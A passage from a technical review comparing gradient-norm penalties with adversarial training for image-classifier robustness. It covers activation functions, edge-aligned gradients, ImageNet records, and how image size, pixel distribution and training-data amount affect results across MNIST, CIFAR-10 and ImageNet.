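Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues worked through the recommendations in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and found no sign of gradient masking in the penalised Swin-B:

- Its accuracy was 54% under 100-step PGD computed on the network itself, and 63.59% when they transferred the attack from the adversarially trained network.
- Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02%.
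- A longer version of AutoAttack, with further loss functions and an extra boundary attack, raised it by 0.08%.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

AutoAttack also includes the gradient-free Square Attack, and the hardened network is an ordinary Swin-B with no unusual components for a specially designed attack to exploit. Even so, 51.58% is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

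In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) independently evaluated a Swin-B released by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues and got a similar result, with 79.1% clean accuracy, 55.6% under 100-step PGD and 53.1% under AutoAttack. They used 1,000 images, so the standard error is about 1.6 points, and they do not specify which released version they tested. This confirms that the released network is robust to standard attacks, but not that someone else could repeat the training and get the same result.

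### The effect of the activation function

The penalty worked much better here than in earlier ImageNet experiments. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the activation function, which each unit in a network applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Older convolutional networks normally use ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Swin Transformers use GELU, a rounded version of ReLU whose slope changes gradually. SiLU is another smooth alternative.

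To isolate the effect, they made copies of a pre-trained ResNet-50 with its ReLU activations replaced by GELU or SiLU. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned the copies for three epochs, and did the same to the ReLU network for consistency. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. In the gradient-penalty runs, the two terms of the objective had equal weights. They measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 4/255.

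| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points for the network trained with the gradient-norm penalty, but by only one point for the adversarially trained network. With GELU, a smooth activation, the penalised network's robust accuracy came within three points of the adversarially trained network's.

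Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say the failure occurs because the gradients of a ReLU network are not differentiable everywhere. Training on the penalty requires differentiating a gradient with respect to the weights, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to work if that derivative does not exist or is misleading.

A single unit with input 1, weight 3 and bias −2.9 illustrates the problem. Its weighted sum is 0.1, so with ReLU the slope of the output with respect to the input is 3. Lowering the bias by slightly more than 0.1 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to 0, which would reduce the penalty. But the slope is constant on each side of the switch, so its derivative with respect to the bias is zero, and gradient descent on the penalty does not change the bias. With SiLU, the slope at the same point is about 1.65 and its derivative with respect to the bias is about 1.5, so gradient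 descent lowers the bias. A ReLU network can still reduce the penalty by shrinking its weights, but training does not account for the units that switch on or off as a result.

In this experiment, ReLU failed at one penalty strength under one training recipe. A clean accuracy of 17% means that training broke down, and a weaker penalty or a slower schedule might have avoided this. ReLU also seems to be less of an obstacle on small images. In an appendix, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results for a PreActResNet-18, a design that normally uses ReLU, and they do not mention replacing it. The penalised network had a clean accuracy of 77.74% and an accuracy of 39.60% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for the adversarially trained network. If the penalised network did use ReLU, a smooth activation is not always necessary.

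Finlay and Oberman's way of computing the penalty may suffer less from the problem. They compared the loss at two nearby points, so their penalty could reflect a unit switching on or off between those points. This might explain how they trained ImageNet networks with a penalty and kept good clean accuracy.

Nobody reran the other early studies with smooth activations in this experiment, so any conclusion about them is an inference. Those that used ReLU and differentiated the gradient exactly may have underestimated what a penalty can do, especially at high strengths. The same applies to the RP-Regularizer if Carbone and colleagues used ReLU, as was usual for convolutional networks. Averaging over random projections would not solve the problem, because training differentiates each term separately and each derivative omits the effect of ReLUs switching on or off. This could partly explain the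 low clean accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks, but their MNIST networks stayed above 97%, so the problem cannot have been severe there. A rerun with GELU or SiLU would settle the question and need fairly little compute, since both datasets are small.

Replacing the ReLUs in a pre-trained network and fine-tuning it briefly before adding the penalty takes a few passes through the data. In this experiment, the hardened network was usable only with this extra step.

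### Gradients that follow edges

Displayed as a picture, the loss gradient of an ordinary network resembles static, while that of a robust network resembles the input image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by correlating the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges there, on logarithmic scales. The correlation was about −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B and 0.57 for both robust networks, so the ordinary network was most sensitive in flat areas such as sky, and the robust ones were most sensitive along outlines.

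They then tested whether edge-like gradients alone could make a network robust. For each training image, they chose a class at random, favouring those the network considered likely. They computed the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the pixels and penalised any difference in direction between this gradient and a map of the image's edges, regardless of the gradient's length. After 128 epochs, the network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

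The direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, but the two may not be independent. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, and the weights add up to zero, so the loss gradient would vanish if all the logit gradients were identical. The edge map of an image is the same whichever class is chosen, so the training pushes the gradients of all the likely classes in the same direction. As long as their lengths are similar, they partly cancel, and the loss gradient shrinks even though the training does not penalise it directly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report a gradient norm for this network, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from this cancellation.

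The result also depended on which gradient was aligned. Aligning the loss gradient itself made no progress in 27 passes. Training did align the absolute values of the logit gradients, but only with signs that flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust.

Other work gives reason for caution about using alignment as a defence. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain image-like gradients as a consequence of robustness to changes that move images off the data manifold, rather than as a cause of robustness. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, tested GAIE, an edge-focused alignment method, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 62.44% under PGD but only 15.42% under a targeted version of AutoAttack's PGD, compared with 24.62% and 28.04% for adversarial training. Such a large drop suggests that GAIE mainly masked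 the gradients used by the simpler attack. However, the tests are not very reliable. *DeepDefense* reports 86% accuracy under AutoAttack for an undefended network, which cannot be right if one of AutoAttack's own components reduces the same network's accuracy to zero.

A network with image-like gradients does not necessarily categorise images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Seventeen other robust classifiers matched individual participants' choices 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

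### Later work and the current ImageNet record

More recent work on making large pre-trained models robust has tended to use adversarial examples. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) starts from CLIP, which was trained to match images with written descriptions, and fine-tunes it on images altered by two-step PGD at 1/255. Extra terms in the objective regularise the model's features and logits on the altered images, but not its loss gradient. Average robust accuracy at 1/255 was 38.39% on classification datasets not used in fine-tuning. This is not comparable with the penalised Swin-B's 72.04% at the same budget, because that figure is for the dataset Swin-B was trained on.

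The ImageNet record has moved well beyond the 2024 result. RobustBench, the main public ranking, lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack but ranks classifiers by "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower if another attack has reduced accuracy further. In Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench's ImageNet entries, a Swin-L with an added component called MeanSparse had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. MeanSparse modifies the internal features of an adversarially trained network after training. The robust figure may be somewhat too high, because a MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists 73.10% for it under an attack that replaces the gradient of the added component with an approximation.

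*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes AdvXL, a framework for adversarial training on very large datasets. It reports that a ViT-g, a very large transformer, beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points after training on the DataComp-1B dataset. If the previous record was the adversarially trained Swin-L's 59.56%, the new one is about 71%.

The penalised Swin-B is thus more than 10 points behind the leader in Bunzel's survey and probably about 19 behind AdvXL. Most of that gap comes from the leaders' larger networks, more data and added components rather than from the penalty, since adversarial training on the same Swin-B reached 56.12%, still 6 points behind the survey's leader and about 15 behind AdvXL. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested only the base size in their ImageNet transformer experiments, so their results do not show whether the penalty would benefit as much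 from scale as adversarial training does. The saving in computing time would matter more for larger networks, but so would a gap of four or five points to anyone competing for the record.

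## Why results differ between MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The last column of the table gives the robust accuracy of the penalised network divided by that of the adversarially trained network in the same study.

| Study and dataset | Pixels | ℓ∞ budget | Attack | Clean accuracy lost, in points | Share of adversarial training's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and colleagues, MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | C&W, transferred | 1.6 | 93% |
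| Carbone and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.3 | C&W, transferred | 19.4 | 68% |
| Jakubovitz and Giryes, MNIST | 784 | none | DeepFool, white-box | gain of 0.2 | – |
| Jakubovitz and Giryes, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | none | DeepFool, white-box | 0.2 | – |
| Jakubovitz and Giryes, CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | none | DeepFool, white-box | gain of 2.9 | – |
| Finlay and Oberman, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 8/255 | best of four, on the network itself | 4.7 | 77% |
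| Finlay and Oberman, ImageNet | 50,176 | 8/255 | best of four, on the network itself | 3.3 (top-5) | – |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | – | 94% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ImageNet | 50,176 | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 6.4 | 92% |

The rows for Carbone and colleagues and for Finlay and Oberman show the penalised network with the highest robust accuracy. The ImageNet row for Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues shows their main Swin-B run. The rows for Jakubovitz and Giryes show results for the loss-gradient penalty.

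Six of the nine rows do not belong in a comparison across datasets:

- Carbone and colleagues used transferred attacks, and their comparison networks trained on a fixed set of altered images. The 93% on MNIST also depends on the attack, since the same network reaches only 53% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network was 68% as accurate as the comparison network even on clean images, so the whole shortfall there is a loss of ordinary accuracy.
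- Jakubovitz and Giryes measured distances, which do not convert into a share of robust accuracy. Their penalty gave 1.05 times the distance of adversarial training on MNIST, 1.16 times on CIFAR-10 and 0.62 times on CIFAR-100, but their adversarial training was weak.
- Finlay and Oberman counted top-5 accuracy on ImageNet and trained no adversarial network there.

The remaining three rows show no decline with image size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached a share of 94% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on ImageNet, where images have 49 times as many pixels. Changing the network's activation function made far more difference than changing the dataset. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share was 22% with ReLU and 92% with GELU. The share also depends on the budget, and for the penalised Swin-B it was higher at smaller budgets.

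Two differences between datasets are harder to attribute to the experimental set-up. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept 89% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.3, while their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% against perturbations about a tenth that size. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, networks trained with Finlay and Oberman's penalty kept 41% top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Researchers have suggested that the number of pixels, the distribution of their values and the number of training images might explain such differences.

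### The number of pixels

An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel value by the full budget, so a larger image gives the attacker more small changes to add up. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred from a linear model that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to $\sqrt d$, because a network with more inputs normally starts training with smaller weights.

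Take a single unit connected to all $d$ values. The usual initialisation draws its weights at random with variance $1/d$, so that the unit's output has about the same size for small and large images. A typical weight then has size $1/\sqrt d$. If an attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by roughly

$$\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \varepsilon\sqrt d$$

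The terms in the unit's normal output have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so that output does not grow in this way. The square root of $d$ is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet at 224×224. At equal budgets, an attack on an ImageNet network should therefore do about seven times as much damage as one on a CIFAR-10 network, and 14 times as much as one on an MNIST network.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same scaling for deep networks of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU activations. Each active path from a pixel to a logit adds the product of its weights to the logit's derivative with respect to that pixel. A wider layer creates more paths but has smaller weights, and under the usual initialisation these effects cancel exactly, so the mean square of each derivative is $1/d$ for any such architecture. As the image grows, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient stays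 constant and its ℓ1 norm, which governs ℓ∞ attacks, grows as $\sqrt d$.

The proof covers only untrained networks without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. ResNet-50 and Swin Transformers both have these connections. Architecture also has some effect. Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, shrinks the gradients in theory. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks of each design on CIFAR-10, and those with average pooling were more robust than those with strided or max-pooling layers at nearly the same accuracy. But their gradients after training were about ten times larger than the theory predicted.

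To test the scaling in trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel. They trained one convolutional network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength. They gave all the networks the same number of parameters and spread out the filters on larger images so that each filter covered the same part of the picture.

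Clean accuracy was the same at all four image sizes. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability grew with it. Stronger PGD training weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about the same point. At any given accuracy, PGD-trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes.

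Copying pixels gives a particularly clear test because it adds no information. A network could average the 64 copies of each original pixel and then classify the result. The derivative for each copy would be 1/64 of the original derivative, so the gradient's ℓ1 norm would stay the same and the network would be no more vulnerable on the larger image. Ordinary training evidently does not produce this solution, so the added vulnerability comes from the trained network rather than the image.

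Some earlier theories attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data, on the assumption that images spread evenly over all the available dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so higher resolution should help a classifier. Their second experiment, which supports this argument, merged ImageNet categories into 12 classes with about 80,000 images of 256×256 pixels and shrank the images instead of enlarging them. Vulnerability again rose with image size, but PGD training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-sized images than on the shrunken ones.

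One weakness of these experiments is that the attack was so small. Its budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of a grey level, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The experiments also varied the strength of PGD training rather than the strength of a gradient penalty. A gradient penalty may behave differently, because on the enlarged images the slope at the original image was on average only half the slope between it and its adversarial version.

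The number of pixels cannot explain the strong results on MNIST. Multiplying $\sqrt d$ by the usual perturbation budgets gives 8.4 for MNIST, 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 6.1 for ImageNet, so by this measure MNIST should be the hardest of the three to defend. The number of pixels could explain much of the difference between Finlay and Oberman's two datasets, partly through the choice of λ. If the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient does not grow with the image while the squared ℓ1 norm grows in proportion to $d$, a squared ℓ2 penalty needs a λ 49 times larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 to penalise the ℓ1 norm equally.

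Finlay and Oberman used the same two values of λ on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 penalty was nominally a squared ℓ1 norm, but their formula for it divides by the number of values, which puts it on the same scale as a squared ℓ2 norm. Their ImageNet penalty may therefore have been far too weak for an 8/255 attack, which is consistent with the small loss of clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues avoided the problem by multiplying the plain ℓ1 norm by the attack budget.

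Training can also outweigh the effect of image size. $\sqrt d$ is seven times larger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, but an adversarially trained Swin-B had a gradient norm about 100 times smaller than an ordinarily trained one at the same resolution. Larger images make an undefended network more fragile and require a stronger penalty, but they do not seem to limit how well a penalty can perform relative to adversarial training.

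### The distribution of pixel values

MNIST digits are nearly binary, so a classifier can undo much of an attack by rounding each pixel. If an image is perfectly binary, rounding at 0.5 removes every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5.

A network can learn a softened form of rounding with two ReLU units per pixel. If $v$ is the pixel value, the function

$$t(v) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(v-0.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-0.7)}{0.4}$$

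is 0 for values up to 0.3, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from 0.7 upwards. An attack of 0.3 on a binary digit changes nothing that the later layers receive. Real digits have some grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, and the attacker can push any value between 0.2 and 0.8 across the midpoint, so the protection is incomplete.

If a photograph's pixel values were spread evenly between black and white, even an attack of 8/255 could push about 6% of them across a threshold at 0.5. Rounding them to black or white would also destroy most of the shading that a classifier needs to recognise the object.

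A gradient penalty does not reliably lead to this solution, even on MNIST. The function $t$ is flat at 0 and 1, so the loss gradient at a binary digit is zero, and so is the penalty. A function that rises from 0 to 1 between 0.02 and 0.05 is also flat at both ends, so its penalty is zero too, but an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can turn every black pixel white. PGD training at a budget of 0.3 does favour the wide flat region, because its training examples cross the narrow one. This could be why the penalised networks of Carbone and colleagues did so much worse than Mądry and colleagues' network at the same budget, even though the penalised networks faced only transferred attacks. $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ may even discourage rounding, because it measures the slope on copies in which the ink has faded to around half brightness, where $t$ is steepest.

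Ding and co-authors tested the influence of pixel values more generally in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019). They made variants of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by transforming the images without changing their content, and found that the robustness of adversarially trained networks was sensitive to these changes. They call the result counter-intuitive and describe their explanations as initial attempts.

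Raising an image's contrast can weaken both the attack and the gradient penalty, even when their settings stay the same. Suppose the contrast of a photograph is tripled around mid-grey and few pixels reach pure black or white. An attack budget of 8/255 is then equivalent to about 2.7/255 on the original photograph. If a network gives the same outputs as it did before the change, its loss gradient is a third as large, so a squared gradient penalty with the same λ is a ninth as large.

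The distribution of pixel values could therefore account for most of the contrast between MNIST and photographs under adversarial training. This is a judgement based on the mechanism, since a decisive test would need MNIST digits with realistic shading or photographs reduced to black and white, at a fixed budget. Pixel distribution explains little of the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because both consist of photographs, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that natural images have approximately the same statistics at every resolution.

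### The amount of training data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that robust classifiers are hard to train at least partly because they need more examples. It proves that even in a simple model of the data, learning a robust classifier can take significantly more examples than learning an accurate one. The result holds for every training algorithm and every type of classifier, so it applies to both gradient penalties and adversarial training. The paper's experiments on popular image datasets showed a similar gap.

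A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose each image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, and belongs to one of two classes. The average image in the first class is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and the average image in the second is the same pattern with the signs reversed. Each value also has random noise with a standard deviation of 7.4. The classifier reverses the signs of the second class's training images, averages them with those of the first class, and labels a new image by comparing it with this average. An attacker may change each value by 0.5.

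| Training images | Typical clean accuracy | Typical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 47% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 98% |

With ten images, the average is still mostly noise. On a clean image, this noise cancels over thousands of values, so the classifier is nearly perfect. But the classifier treats the noise as part of the pattern, so an attacker can exploit it in every value at once. Averaging more examples reduces the noise and leaves the attacker less to exploit.

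If the input values were exactly +1 or −1, and noise only flipped some of them, rounding would remove the attacker's change before classification. Robust accuracy would then equal clean accuracy, with no extra examples needed. This suggests that robustness should require much less extra data on near-binary MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The two training sets are almost equal in size (60,000 and 50,000 images), so a shortage of data can explain the difference in results only if CIFAR-10 needs more examples.

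ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, some 25 times as many as CIFAR-10, but they are spread over 1,000 classes. It therefore has only roughly 1,300 images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for MNIST. Whether ImageNet counts as larger than CIFAR-10 depends on how much a network can learn about one class from images of the others.

The extra examples may not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the expected error under attack into one part for the stability of predictions and another for ordinary accuracy, and only the accuracy part depends on labels. They show that with enough unlabelled images, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning, and their training method improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A Jacobian penalty could also use unlabelled images,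 since it doesn't require the true class. A penalty on the loss gradient could use them too if the network's own prediction replaced the true class.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) concludes that more training data can improve a robust model's accuracy on unaltered test images, reduce it, or produce "double descent", in which the error falls, rises and then falls again. It also cites a proof by Chen and others that a larger training set can widen the performance gap between a robust model and an ordinary one. These results qualify the claim of Schmidt and colleagues but do not contradict it, because they do not concern accuracy under attack.

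In the experiment with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the gradient norm grew with $\sqrt d$ only on test images. On training images it became independent of image size, even without any defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images a network tends to return to the large gradients it had at initialisation. If so, image size matters most where training images are scarce, and the explanations based on the number of pixels and the amount of data overlap.

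A shortage of training data could explain much of the low robust accuracy on photographs, for both gradient penalties and adversarial training, but it does not obviously explain why penalties fall further behind adversarial training on one dataset than on another. The best CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results come from networks trained on extra images, although those networks are also larger. A shortage that limits every method should lower both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio in the table's last column.

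### A fair test across datasets

Comparing MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet directly changes all three properties at once, along with the number of classes. A better test would start from one collection of large photographs, such as the 12-class version of ImageNet, and alter one property at a time. Researchers could shrink the photographs, remove training images, or push the pixel values towards black and white. Everything else would stay constant:

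- **Network:** the same architecture and activation function, with filters that cover the same part of the picture at every size. Either all the networks should start from pre-trained weights or none should.
- **Penalty strength:** a weight chosen separately for each version of the data by the same rule, for example the weight that costs three points of clean accuracy. The same λ does not mean the same pressure when the image size or the contrast changes.
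- **Comparison:** a network trained on fresh PGD examples for every version of the data, with its strength adjusted to give the same clean accuracy as the penalised network.
- **Attack:** AutoAttack on the network itself, at several budgets. For versions with altered contrast, the budget should appear both in the new pixel values and in the equivalent original ones.
- **End of training:** the same stopping rule. On the largest CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the loss on test images start to rise after about 40 to 50 passes while accuracy was still improving, and vulnerability rose with the loss. Stopping at the lowest loss therefore gives a more robust network than stopping at the highest accuracy.

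Each combination also needs several runs. The six penalised MNIST networks in Carbone and colleagues' work differed by up to 16 points under PGD for no clear reason, more than many of the differences between datasets that such a test would try to explain.
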